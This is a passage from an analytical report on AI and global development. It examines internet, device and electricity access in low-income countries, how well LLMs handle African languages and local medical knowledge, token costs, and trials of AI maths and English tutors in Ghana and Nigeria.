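Schellekens notes that developers often use indigenous knowledge without the consent of the people it came from or any benefit to them. Supporters of data sovereignty want countries or communities to control such data. Society and AI's *Brain Drain 2.0* calls for schools to run AI on local infrastructure and for governments to tax data extraction as they tax mining. It also argues that poor countries need not compete in the same AI race as rich ones. UNDP prefers that neighbouring countries share computing power, data and models, because few can afford to build everything themselves.

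Countries that run AI models locally to avoid depending on foreign providers may have to use models less capable than the best foreign ones, and a patient who needs advice today may care more about its quality than about where the model runs. Countries already import vaccines and phones because they would often have none otherwise. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a compromise, but they still require chips and engineers.

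### Does it matter if the gains are unequal?

Optimists have several replies to the second argument. Speech and translation could make AI easier to use for people who cannot read or who speak only a local language. Software that adapts to each student could help those who are furthest behind. UNDP itself says that divergence is not inevitable, and reports that nearly 70% of AI's 1.2 billion users were in developing countries. But those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so people there were still less likely to use AI than people elsewhere.

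Some optimists would also say that a wider gap is acceptable if poor people are better off. If an AI tutor raised poor students' scores by 0.1 SD and rich students' by 0.3 SD, the poor students would still have learned more than they would have without it. This argument is convincing where the benefit does not depend on what others have. A child who survives malaria, for example, is no worse off because a richer child received even better care. The argument is less convincing where people compete, as they do for university places and jobs, because poor students could learn more and still lose those places and jobs to richer students whose scores rose further.

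### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to six points, on which each view expects something different.

| Point | Optimists expect | Those who think advice is seldom what is missing expect | Those who think gains go to people already ahead expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Phones and falling prices bring AI to most poor people | Many people get access, but few keep using it for study or health | Richer, urban and better-educated people use it first and most |
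| Language | Speech and translation make AI useful in many local languages | People understand the advice better but often still cannot act on it | Quality stays highest in English and other dominant languages |
| Learning | Students learn more, even where teachers are scarce | Gains appear mainly in well-run schools or with extra teaching | Average scores may rise, but stronger students gain most |
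| Care | Better decisions make patients healthier | Notes and plans improve more than treatment or health | Well-equipped clinics improve most |
| Cost | AI becomes cheaper per person helped than other programmes | Staff, training and supplies cost far more than the AI, and spending on them directly often does more good | Poor countries pay foreign companies and come to depend on them |
| Development | Wide access improves health, skills and incomes | Little changes unless institutions improve too | Poor countries may benefit, but rich ones benefit more |

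## Devices, electricity, networks and price

Most people in low-income countries cannot yet use a chatbot on their own phone. ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income countries (ITU, 2026). Its *Measuring digital development* (2025) put the low-income share at 23%, but the agency revises its estimates for past years, so the difference is not one year's growth.

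In the 2025 figures, 14% of rural people in low-income countries were online, compared with around 40% of people in towns. Women in Africa were 22% less likely than men to use the internet.

To use a chatbot, a person needs electricity, a mobile signal, a device, money for data and usually the ability to read and type. Some chatbots also require a paid subscription.

### Electricity

The World Bank (2026) and four partner agencies estimate that 655 million people had no electricity in 2024. More than 560 million of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa, where they made up over two-fifths of the population. About four in five of those lived in the region's rural areas, where the number without electricity grew from 376 million in 2010 to 447 million in 2024. Agencies record access to electricity by household, so the figures have no useful split by sex.

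The number of people without electricity is falling slowly because populations are growing. SEforALL's *Universal Electricity Access by 2030* reports that 89 million people gained electricity in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million. The organisation expects 644 million people to be without it in 2030. Some people without electricity live near a power line but cannot afford the connection fee or the wiring.

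People without electricity at home can own a phone because they can charge it at a shop or from a small solar panel. Poor electricity supply is a bigger problem for school computer labs and clinics, which must keep many devices and a router running. Even the Nigerian after-school programme, which used schools with computer labs, had power and internet failures.

### Mobile coverage

Mobile networks reach more people than electricity does. ITU estimates that 97% of people worldwide live within range of a 3G or faster signal. 3G is enough for text chat but often slow for images and live speech. According to ITU, faster 4G networks covered 56% of people in low-income countries in 2025, and 38% of those in rural areas. By 2026, 5G covered 4% of people in low-income countries.

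4G coverage is higher in Africa as a whole, because it includes middle-income countries such as Egypt and South Africa. The *GSMA Digital Africa Index 2026* (Baburajan, 2026), from the trade association of mobile operators, reports that 4G covered 83% of Africans in 2025.

### Phones

ITU estimates that 57% of people aged ten and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone of any kind. Worldwide, 87% of men and boys and 78% of women and girls owned one in 2025.

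GSMA estimates that 24% of Africa's population owned a smartphone in 2024, compared with 56% worldwide, according to TelecomLead's *Africa Mobile Internet Usage Gap Widens*. Malinga (2026), in *Smartphone gap keeps African women offline*, reports that 34% of women in sub-Saharan Africa own a smartphone and that they are 22% less likely to own one than men, which implies that about 44% of men do. These numbers are higher than 24% probably because they leave out children.

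Semafor reported in 2025 that 60% of Africa's mobile internet subscribers used 3G smartphones or feature phones (basic phones with buttons and a small screen). These devices may be able to open a simple web page or messaging app but not a chatbot's own app.

The main obstacle is price. At the end of 2025, the cheapest kind of internet-enabled phone cost the poorest fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa 76% of a month's income, down from 87% the previous year, according to GSMA. Across all low- and middle-income countries, the figure was 44%.

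That trend has probably reversed, partly because demand for memory from AI data centres has pushed up the price of the chips that phones use. GSMA reports that memory prices more than doubled between the third quarter of 2025 and early 2026, then rose by another 80–90% in the second quarter, which makes them at least 3.6 times as high as in the third quarter of 2025. Sales of phones under $100 have collapsed. GSMA had calculated that a $30 smartphone would be affordable for almost 1.6 billion more people, but now says that manufacturers cannot reach that price.

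GSMA represents mobile operators, which earn more when more people own smartphones, so it has a commercial interest in cheaper smartphones. Its price figures are still consistent with the low rates of ownership.

### Data and subscriptions

According to ITU, the cheapest monthly data plan with at least 5 gigabytes had a median price in 2026 of 1.2% of average income worldwide but 6.1% in the least developed countries. The usual affordability target is 2%. The United Nations' list of least developed countries overlaps heavily with the low-income group. In a country at the top of the low-income band, with an income of $1,175 per person, 6.1% would be about $6 a month. Poor people earn less than the average, so the plan would take a larger share of their income.

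ITU's *Internet access prices continue to fall* (2025) found that mobile data cost about 22 times as large a share of income in low-income countries as in high-income ones. A fixed connection in low-income countries, where available, cost more than a quarter of average income. Very few people there have one, so most cannot rely on home Wi-Fi.

Text chat, however, needs little data. A 300-word answer is about 2 kilobytes, so even with everything else an app downloads, a month of daily questions would use a small part of a 5-gigabyte plan. Data prices matter more for video lessons and long spoken conversations, and for people who cannot afford even a small bundle.

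The main chatbots have free versions, usually with limits on use or on access to the best models. Most people in low-income countries cannot afford the paid versions. OpenAI's cheaper subscription, ChatGPT Go, cost $8 a month in the United States when the company extended it worldwide in January 2026. A year at that price would cost $96, or 8% of an annual income of $1,175. OpenAI charges less in some countries, including India.

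### Reading, typing and digital skills

UNESCO estimates that only around six in ten adults in low-income countries can read and write a simple sentence. The share is lower among women than among men. Voice interfaces can help people who cannot read, if the software recognises their language.

Literate people may also struggle if they lack digital skills, which GSMA surveys find to be the second-largest barrier to using mobile internet, after the price of a phone. Few countries measure these skills well. Only eight had given ITU data on overall skills by 2025, and the share of internet users with at least basic skills ranged from 16% to 74%. ITU counted people as having at least basic skills if they had recently done at least one activity, such as changing a privacy setting or checking whether information was reliable, in each of five areas. Checking information matters when using chatbots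 because they can state false information confidently.

### Why more people lack a phone than a signal

According to GSMA, 3.4 billion people do not use mobile internet on their own device. Of these, 3.1 billion have a mobile broadband signal but do not use it, a group GSMA calls the "usage gap". The rest have no signal and make up the "coverage gap".

TelecomLead reports that Africa's coverage gap fell from 41% of the population in 2015 to 9% in 2024, while its usage gap grew by nearly 20 percentage points to 64%. Coverage therefore rose by 32 percentage points, but the share of Africans using mobile internet rose by only about 12 points.

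When an operator switches on a new mast, everyone nearby who had no mobile internet signal moves at once from the coverage gap (people without a signal) to the usage gap (people who have a signal but don't use it). Each person leaves the usage gap only after getting a phone, paying for data and learning to go online. Building more masts can therefore widen the usage gap even while the number of users grows.

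The usage gap overstates how many people have no access at all, because it includes young children (about two-fifths of Africans are under 15) and people who go online with someone else's phone. Phone sharing may help explain why ITU found 36% of Africans using the internet in 2025, while Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* gives 28% using mobile internet on their own devices.

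Women and rural people are more likely to be offline. In low- and middle-income countries, 810 million women and 595 million men do not use mobile internet, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). Malinga reports that women in these countries are 12% less likely than men to use mobile internet, and 26% less likely in sub-Saharan Africa. Devex cites GSMA's 2025 estimate that rural adults are 25% less likely than urban adults to use it.

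### An example of multiplying along the chain

A simple way to estimate how many people could use a chatbot on their own smartphone is to multiply the share who have each thing they need. In Africa, about 60% of people have electricity at home, 92% have a mobile broadband signal and 24% own a smartphone:

0.60 × 0.92 × 0.24 = 0.13, or 13%

If about two-thirds can read, the estimate falls to 9%.

This calculation assumes that the advantages are independent, so that a smartphone owner is no more likely than anyone else to have electricity or be able to read. But people who have one of these advantages tend to have the others. If every smartphone owner had electricity and a signal and could read, the share would be 24%, and the true figure is probably much closer to that than to 9%.

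The assumption also affects which barriers seem worth removing. Most people without electricity also have no smartphone, so electricity alone would help far fewer people get online than simple multiplication implies. By that calculation, giving everyone electricity would raise the share from 13% to 22%.

A more accurate method is to measure each step only among people who passed the previous ones. By GSMA's figures, 92% of Africans have a signal, and 30% of those use mobile internet on their own device, so the share of all Africans who use it this way is 28%. This is slightly more than the share with smartphones, partly because some people go online with feature phones.

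### How many people use AI

People who are able to use AI do not always use it. Three AI companies have published estimates of AI use by country, each based mainly on its own products.

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (January 2026) estimated that about 16% of the world's people used a generative AI tool in the second half of 2025. Among people of working age, the share was about 25% in the Global North and 14% in the Global South. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share of any country, at 64%. Microsoft uses data on the use of its own software, then adjusts for the other devices people use and for how many people are online. This method is weakest where few people own computers and most go online by phone, as in much of Africa.

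Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age people. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, while Singapore scored more than 4. The index covers only Claude, which is popular with programmers, so the scores may reflect where software developers work more than where students use chatbots.

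*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found, using OpenAI's data, that by May 2025 use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. Fast growth from a very low level can still leave most people without access. The study also does not cover other companies' chatbots, such as the Meta AI assistant in WhatsApp.

All three sources report that people in poor countries use AI less than people in richer ones. None measures how many people use it to study or get medical advice, and they may count several people who share a phone or account as one user.

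### Shared devices in schools and clinics

People who don't own a device can still benefit from one that belongs to a school or clinic. If a school had 30 tablets and students worked in pairs, as they did in the Sierra Leone trial, 60 students could use them at once. If ten different classes of this size each used the tablets once a week, 20 students would share each tablet, or 600 in total.

However, students can use the tutor only during scheduled sessions. Children who are out of school have no access, and a broken charger can keep a whole class from using it.

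Sharing a device works better in clinics, where a nurse with one connected phone or computer can use decision support for every patient, including those who have no phone and cannot read. This is one reason AI for health workers could reach poor people sooner than AI that patients use directly.

### Phone calls from basic phones

A caller can also speak to an LLM from a phone with no internet access. Software on a server turns the caller's speech into text, passes it to the LLM and reads the answer aloud. Viamo, a company that runs telephone information services in Africa and Asia, has built such a service.

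Phone calls could reach many more people than apps. In 2025, 66% of Africans owned a mobile phone but only 36% used the internet, according to ITU. Callers do not need a data plan or the ability to read. But somebody must pay for the airtime, a bad line makes speech recognition less accurate, and callers cannot look back at a long explanation or send a photograph of a rash. Calls therefore suit short health questions better than algebra lessons.

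### Models that run offline

Once downloaded, small LLMs can run on a phone without a signal or a data plan. Google's Gemma 3n, released in 2025, was designed for this and needs about 2 to 3 gigabytes of memory. Feature phones and the cheapest smartphones don't have enough memory to run it. The rise in memory prices makes phones harder to afford and this approach more expensive.

Small models also store fewer facts than large ones, which makes them riskier for medical advice than for practice in basic arithmetic. A school could instead run a larger model on one computer and let students connect over local Wi-Fi. This needs reliable electricity and someone who can maintain the computer, but no internet connection.

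### Messaging apps and WhatsApp's rules

Many projects use WhatsApp because people already have it and know how to use it. Rori, a mathematics tutor for students in Ghana and elsewhere, is one example. The disadvantage is that Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can change the terms.

In October 2025 Meta announced that companies whose main product is an AI assistant could no longer offer it through WhatsApp's business tools. The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. ChatGPT, which more than 50 million people had used on WhatsApp, and Microsoft's Copilot both left the app, while Meta's own assistant stayed. Meta said that general-purpose chatbots put a heavy load on a system it had built for businesses to talk to customers.

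Businesses may still use AI to support another service, such as answering a shop's customers, so a clinic can probably use it to answer patients' questions. The terms are less clear about a tutor such as Rori. It teaches one subject, so it is not a general-purpose chatbot, but AI may be the main thing it offers, and Meta has wide discretion to decide what the terms cover.

Competition regulators objected because the rule removed Meta's rivals from a widely used app. Italy's authority ordered Meta to suspend the rule in December 2025, and Brazil's did the same in January 2026. The European Commission told Meta in February that it intended to impose a similar order, and in March Meta offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a fee. These measures did not protect services in Ghana or Kenya. A project can reduce the risk by also working over text messages, phone calls or another app, but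 each costs money to build and maintain.

### Free subscriptions

AI companies have also given away paid plans. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go. Google and the mobile operator Jio offered 18 free months of a paid Gemini plan, but only to Jio customers with an unlimited 5G plan. Google also offered a free year to university students in several African countries, including Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria.

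These offers remove the subscription price, which is an obstacle mainly for people who already have a suitable device, electricity and an internet connection. A farmer with a basic phone gains nothing from a free Gemini plan, and fewer than one in ten young people in sub-Saharan Africa go to university. Free plans can still help students and teachers who are online but cannot pay $8 a month. The offers also expire, and companies make them partly to win future paying customers, so a school that builds lessons around one needs a plan for when it ends.

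## Local languages and local knowledge

An AI tutor or health assistant is of little use to people whose language it handles badly. The best models of 2026 answer written exam questions in Swahili or Hindi almost as well as in English. They do worse in languages with less text online, and models small enough to run on a phone do much worse. Models also handle speech less well than text. Even an LLM that writes a language well may lack information about which diseases are common locally or which drugs the national guidelines recommend.

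### Why quality depends on the language

An LLM learns a language mostly by training on text, and most languages have little text online. In FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages for training LLMs in languages other than English, 13.3% of documents are in Russian and less than 0.5% are in African languages combined, according to *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026). Africa has over 2,000 languages, but only 53 have an active Wikipedia. Researchers call languages with little digital text or recorded speech "low-resource".

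A language can have millions of speakers and still be low-resource, meaning that there is little data in it for training AI models. *Where Are We?* (2025) links this shortage partly to government language policy. Where schools, courts and ministries work in English or French, people have fewer reasons to write in other languages.

Developers also have few ways to measure how well their models work in local languages. Many multilingual tests are built on FLORES-200, a set of sentences in about 200 languages. It includes 57 African languages, fewer than 3% of those spoken on the continent.

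A third disadvantage comes from the tokeniser, the software that cuts text into pieces called tokens before the LLM processes it. A common English word is usually one token, but words in other languages are often split into several, because tokenisers keep a string whole only if it was frequent in their training text. Companies charge by the token and LLMs write one token at a time, so the same answer costs more and takes longer in those languages.

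### An example of the extra cost

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) counted tokens in professional translations of the same sentences. GPT-5's tokeniser used 1.22 tokens per word in English and 8.97 in Amharic, which has its own script.

One of Somide's examples is a health triage service that handles 200,000 queries a month. Each query has 1,000 words and each answer 1,500. GPT-5 cost $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, so one query in English costs:

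- Reading: 1,000 × 1.22 × $2.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.003
- Writing: 1,500 × 1.22 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.018

That is about 2.1 cents. The same calculation for other languages gives:

| Language | Tokens per word | Cost per query | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 2.1 cents | $51,000 |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 3.3 cents | $79,000 |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 4.0 cents | $95,000 |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 15.7 cents | $377,000 |

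An Amharic answer would also take about seven times as long to generate.

The Amharic figures are probably too high, because the calculation assumes that a text has the same number of words in every language. One Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English. If 1,000 English words became 750 in Amharic, the Amharic bill would be about 5.5 times the English bill, not 7.4 times. For languages that use more words than English, the calculation underestimates the cost.

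Switching to another model can save more money than using a local language adds. Google's Gemma 4 uses only 3.04 tokens per Amharic word and costs less per token than GPT-5. At the prices Somide gives, the Amharic service would cost about $13,500 a year on Gemma 4, much less than the English service on GPT-5. This comparison does not cover the quality of the advice.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI models give worse answers in languages that need more tokens. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy tended to be lower in African languages with more tokens per word, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of its tests. Somide found no clear link across 15 languages with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It scored 59% in Amharic, which has a high token count, but 37% in Wolof, which needs only about 1.5 times as many tokens per word as English. The amount of training text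 in a language probably matters more than its token count.

### The gap in written language

In early 2026 Anthropic tested its own and rival models on Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages. These are some of the scores:

| Language | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.4% | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Nepali | 91.8% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
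| Swahili | 90.6% | 88.7% | 88.9% |
| Amharic | 90.3% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| Hausa | 88.8% | 86.7% | 85.0% |
| Igbo | 88.1% | 85.3% | 80.8% |
| Yoruba | 86.2% | 82.4% | 81.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro got 13.8% of questions wrong in Yoruba, about two and a half times its 5.6% error rate in English.

The gap is smaller for the main Indian languages. On a separate test of ten of these languages, Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.3% in Hindi and 95.0% in English. Its lowest score was 91.3%, in Malayalam.

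Newer models have since replaced these. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports an average of 94.0% across the 42 languages, compared with 90.1% for Opus 4.6. It does not give scores by language, but if the 30 languages with more training text averaged 95–96%, the 12 low-resource ones would average about 89–92%, up from 85.5% with Opus 4.6.

The gap between models' scores in English and in low-resource languages has narrowed quickly. An updated version of *AfroBench* (2023) found that GPT-4o scored more than 25 points higher in English than in 14 African languages. Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, released in 2025, scored 14 points higher in English on a shorter version of the same benchmark. In the early 2026 Global MMLU results, Gemini 3 Pro's average gap across the 12 low-resource languages was 5 points, but this is a different test, so the numbers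 show the direction of change better than its exact speed. Claude models show the same trend. In Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, older models' Yoruba scores are between 46% and 79% of their English scores, compared with 87% for Opus 4.6.

There are several reasons why users may get worse results than these scores suggest:

- **Writing.** Multiple-choice questions test whether a model understands a language, but a tutor must also write it. Azime and colleagues found translation into African languages notably harder for LLMs than tasks that mainly test understanding. Writing is improving too, but unevenly. In the scientific translations that *AfriScience-MT* (2026) examined, the accuracy-error score for Amharic fell from 5.5 with GPT-4o to 1.4 with GPT-5.4, while the score for Luganda fell only from 3.7 to 2.1.
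- **Missing languages.** Global MMLU leaves out Wolof and Twi, two of the weakest languages in GPT-4o's results, and nearly all of Africa's smaller languages.
- **Cheaper settings.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on Global MMLU when it reasoned at length before answering than when it did not. Free and low-cost services often limit this reasoning because it uses more tokens.

Health workers face the same problem. In Rwanda, for example, LLMs gave worse answers to their questions in Kinyarwanda than in English.

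### Speech

Voice can help people who cannot read. It can also help people who learned to read only in English or French, which MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* describes as common among speakers of African languages.

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. A rate of 20% means about one error for every five words. Some errors do no harm, but mistaking "two days" for "ten days" could change medical advice. In Yoruba, the words for husband, hoe and vehicle differ only in pitch.

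OpenAI's Whisper speech model, released in 2022, made so many errors in Yoruba, Hausa and Amharic that its transcripts were close to useless. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, which covers more than 1,600 languages. Meta reported that the model gets fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of those languages. That is a big advance, but one wrong letter can spoil a word. If errors fell at random on five-letter words, a 10% character error rate would spoil about 41% of words (1 − 0.9⁵). Real errors tend to cluster in the same words, so the true share would be lower.

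Many speech recognition tests use sentences read aloud in quiet rooms. Recognition is less reliable on the unscripted speech of callers, who hesitate, correct themselves and may have children crying in the background. Quality also varies widely among the African languages that speech products officially support.

Dialects and mixed languages make speech recognition even harder. Software trained on Swahili news broadcasts may transcribe everyday speech in Nairobi poorly, because people there switch to English or the local slang, Sheng, in mid-sentence. A Nigerian patient may describe symptoms in Yoruba and name the medicine in English. If the software identifies the speech as Yoruba and transcribes everything in that language, it may turn the drug's name into a similar-sounding Yoruba word.

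Errors in speech recognition add to the LLM's own mistakes. If the speech recognition software captured the important facts in 90% of calls and the LLM then gave good advice in 90% of those, only 81% of callers would get good advice based on what they said. A phone service can catch some mistakes by repeating the key facts and asking the caller to confirm them, but this makes calls longer and more expensive.

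### Fluent answers without local knowledge

Several kinds of local knowledge affect whether an answer is useful:

- **Disease patterns.** A fever is much more likely to be malaria in rural Nigeria than in London, so the same symptoms call for different tests.
- **Guidelines.** Countries recommend different drugs and referral rules, and may change them after a model's training ends.
- **Supplies.** A clinic's stock changes from week to week, so a model cannot learn it in training.
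- **Curricula.** A correct explanation may use a method that the teacher has not taught or the examiner will not accept.

Translated exams test little local knowledge. INCLUDE, a test in 44 languages, instead takes its questions from regional school and professional exams. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.5% on INCLUDE, compared with 93.2% on Global MMLU, a translated exam. The two tests cover different languages, which limits the comparison, but the scores suggest the best models know a lot of local material.

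Small models are much less accurate than large ones on questions about local culture. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) tests models on such questions in African languages. In one set of results for nine languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy ranged from 51% in Oromo to 82% in Hausa. The larger version of Gemma 3n, Google's model for phones, scored between 9% and 26%. Running a model offline in these languages therefore means accepting much lower quality at present.

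For schools, developers can build the curriculum into the product. Adam and Lester describe adaptive practice software from EIDU that follows Kenya's competency-based curriculum and an app called Chimple that follows India's national standards. In trials, students learned more with each product, but the trials did not isolate the effect of matching the curriculum.

### AfriMed-QA

*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of medical knowledge from Africa. Its roughly 15,000 questions cover 32 specialties and come from contributors at more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries. Some are multiple-choice exam questions, some need a short written answer, and many are questions that members of the public might ask.

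In tests of 30 LLMs, the models did worse on the African multiple-choice questions than on questions from the US medical licensing exam, and small models had difficulty reaching a pass mark. Models with special medical training did worse than general ones. Members of the public still tended to prefer the LLMs' answers to those of clinicians, but this may reflect how clear and complete the answers seemed more than whether they were right.

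Scores on AfriMed-QA have risen since. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025), which introduces a Chinese medical LLM, lists ten results on the test, between 67% and 86%.

AfriMed-QA's main limitation is that it is in English. It tests how well a model answers questions about African medicine, but not how well it can explain the answers in a language such as Hausa. Most of the multiple-choice questions came from West Africa, so the results are weaker evidence about other regions. Like any written exam, it also doesn't test the ability to question and examine a patient.

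### Fever triage in Nigeria

*ÌyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tests LLMs on a narrower task, deciding what to do with a patient who has a fever at a Nigerian primary health centre. The researchers generated 200 fictional cases using statistics from 1,200 real visits to 19 centres in Oyo State in April 2026. Each case gives details such as age, temperature, symptoms and malaria test result. The LLM must choose whether to refer the patient immediately, refer them the same day or treat them at the centre.

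| Model | Correct decisions | Emergencies not sent for local treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.5% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 59.5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 1.0% | 100% |
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.5% | 100% |

The perfect safety scores of Qwen 3 and GPT OSS are weak evidence that the models are safe. Both models almost never answered in the required format, and the benchmark counted these failures as safe because they did not include "treat here". The limit of 150 tokens per answer may have cut the models off before they reached a decision.

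Half of the cases were emergencies, so a rule that referred every patient immediately would have got 50% of decisions right and scored 100% on safety, beating two of the Llama models. The safety score does not count unnecessary referrals, but the rule would have sent every patient with simple malaria on a costly trip to hospital.

The answers used as correct are also uncertain. One author assigned them all, and no panel of doctors checked them. That author also founded the Iyawo platform, which runs on Claude Sonnet, the model that ranked first. The paper's counts are inconsistent. It lists 47 cases of simple malaria that should be treated at the centre, but only 40 cases of any kind with that answer.

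The researchers conclude that systems with WHO guidelines built in outperform general models. Their experiment did not test this, because every model received the same prompt, which named the guidelines but did not include their text. The results do suggest that the small models most suitable for offline clinics make many more triage errors than larger ones. Studies that compare AI advice for real patients with national guidelines, as researchers have done in Kenya, are better evidence about safety.

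### New data and further training

Several projects are collecting the speech data that models lack. African Next Voices has recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, including conversations about farming, health and education. The Gates Foundation gave it $2.2 million, or about $240 per recorded hour. WAXAL, which Google and African institutions released in February 2026, has about 1,250 hours of transcribed speech in 21 languages. Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, has produced many of the text datasets and tests for African languages.

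The evidence that new data helps is strongest for speech. The NaijaVoices project collected 1,800 hours of speech in Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba. Further training (fine-tuning) on these recordings cut the word error rate of Whisper, a speech recognition model, by about three-quarters on average. Gains are probably smaller on speech that differs from the recordings, such as a call from a noisy clinic.

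Results for text are more modest. In one set of experiments with more than 400 fine-tuned models, scores in African languages rose by an average of 5.6%. *AfriqueLLM* (2026) gives open models further training on African-language text. In *AfrIFact* (2026), one of these models, AfriqueQwen-14B, scored 35% or 71%, depending on the set-up, on a test of claims about local culture and news, while GPT-5.2 scored about 82%. Fine-tuning can help, but a newer and larger general model may help more.

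### Translation and local guidelines

A cheaper remedy is to translate the question into English, let the LLM answer and translate the answer back. *IrokoBench* (2024) found that translating test questions into English narrowed the gap for large models trained mostly on English, such as Gemma 2 27B. The method is less attractive with today's best models. If a model scores only five points lower in Swahili than in English, translation helps only if errors in both directions together lower the score by less than five points.

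Developers can also give the LLM documents to consult, such as a national treatment guideline, and instruct it to base its answers on them. Updating a document is much easier than retraining a model, but the software must find the right passage and the model must use it correctly. In *AfrIFact*, which tested GPT-5.2 on claims about culture and news in ten African languages, giving the model evidence raised its average score only from 80% to 82%. The score rose from 69% to 82% in Zulu but fell from 92% to 78% in Twi. The effect on medical advice could be quite different.

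Tokenisers also limit this method. By Somide's count, a model that can process about 105,000 English words at once can process only about 14,000 Amharic ones. Keeping the guidelines in English avoids this limit, provided the model can explain them well in Amharic.

The software needs a connection to stock records that staff keep up to date, because guidelines don't list what a clinic has in stock today.

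### Who owns the data and who gets paid

Google says its African partners, which include Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana, own the WAXAL data they collected. Ownership does not guarantee them income, because the open licence lets companies anywhere use the data in their products without paying.

Projects differ in whether they pay the people who record speech for them. Mozilla's Common Voice has relied on volunteers. Meta says that its local partners paid the people who recorded new speech for Omnilingual ASR. Karya, an Indian non-profit, has paid speakers about $5 an hour, far above the local minimum wage, and gives them a share of the money when it resells their work. People whose web pages and articles end up in text datasets are usually not paid.

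Some projects' licences set different terms for different users. NaijaVoices is free for research but not for commercial use. Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, drafted by African lawyers, people in developing countries can use data freely, while users elsewhere are expected to share the benefits. Such terms could bring money to the communities that supply the data, but they could also lead large companies to leave a language out, especially if its speakers have little money to spend. An open licence makes it more likely that the language will work in popular chatbots, but gives its speakers no say over the price.

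## AI tutors in supervised school sessions

Trials in Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone avoided most problems of access. The organisers supplied devices and a connection, and students used the tutor at school with a teacher in the room. In each country, students offered the tutor finished about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation ahead of students without it.

These are large gains for programmes that lasted weeks or months, but weaknesses in each trial make the true effects uncertain. In Ghana and Nigeria, students who used the tutor also got extra study time, which may explain part of the gain. In Sierra Leone, the tutor replaced ordinary lessons, so that result is better evidence of the tutor's own effect.

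### Ghana: Rori in study hall

Rori teaches mathematics over WhatsApp. Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested it in 11 Ghanaian schools belonging to Rising Academies, the network that created Rori. One of the researchers worked for the network. Five schools, chosen by lottery, received Rori, and the other six continued as usual.

Students at the five schools used Rori on a phone in two 30-minute study-hall sessions a week. They worked independently while a teacher stayed in the room to deal with technical problems. Both groups of schools kept the same regular mathematics lessons.

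Rori relies on LLMs much less than a chatbot such as ChatGPT does. It takes students through over 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions. A student who gets stuck receives a hint and then a worked solution. Language models interpret what students type and let them chat about their goals. Henkel and colleagues do not report how much of the conversation an LLM generated, but the trial probably tested practice software with a chat interface more than it tested an LLM as a tutor.

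Students took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. Those without Rori improved by 2.1 questions and those with it by 5.1, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations.

The margin of error is larger than the paper implies, because its analysis treats the lottery as if it had assigned students individually, when it assigned whole schools, of which there were 11. If a tenth of the variation in students' progress was between schools, the 95% confidence interval would run from just below zero to about six questions.

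Of the students who took the first test, 80% in the comparison schools also took the second, but only 70% in the Rori schools did. Those who missed the second test had started with lower scores. Henkel and colleagues argue that this does not affect the result, because they measured each student's progress from their own starting point. These absences would still bias the result if the students missing from the Rori schools would have progressed more slowly than those who took both tests.

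The test was too easy for some older students, who got full marks at the start and so could not improve their scores. That would make the measured gain smaller than the real one. The trial also provides little evidence about harder mathematics, since the questions covered material from grades 3 to 5.

### Nigeria: Copilot after school

The World Bank trial took place in June and July 2024 at nine public schools in Benin City, all of which had computer labs. The students were in their first year of senior secondary school and typically 15 years old. The programme offered them twelve 90-minute sessions of English, two a week, using Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4.

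About 30 students attended each session, two to a computer. The teacher gave an opening prompt, and each pair then talked freely with Copilot. The prompts followed the national curriculum, used Nigerian names and customs in examples, and instructed Copilot to tutor students rather than give them answers. Teachers had three days of training and a written guide for each session. The project had 55 tutors and monitors, including reserves, for 657 students, about one for every 12.

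A lottery assigned 657 volunteers to the sessions and 671 to a comparison group, which had only ordinary lessons. The volunteers made up 52% of eligible students. Their earlier exam scores were similar to those of other students, slightly higher in the first term and slightly lower in the second. But they were willing to stay after school, and a compulsory programme would include many students who are not.

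The World Bank reported these gains:

| Test | Gain |
|---|---|
| Project's test, all questions | 0.31 SD |
| English questions | 0.24 SD |
| Questions about AI | 0.31 SD |
| Questions about digital skills | 0.14 SD |
| School's own English exam | 0.21 SD |

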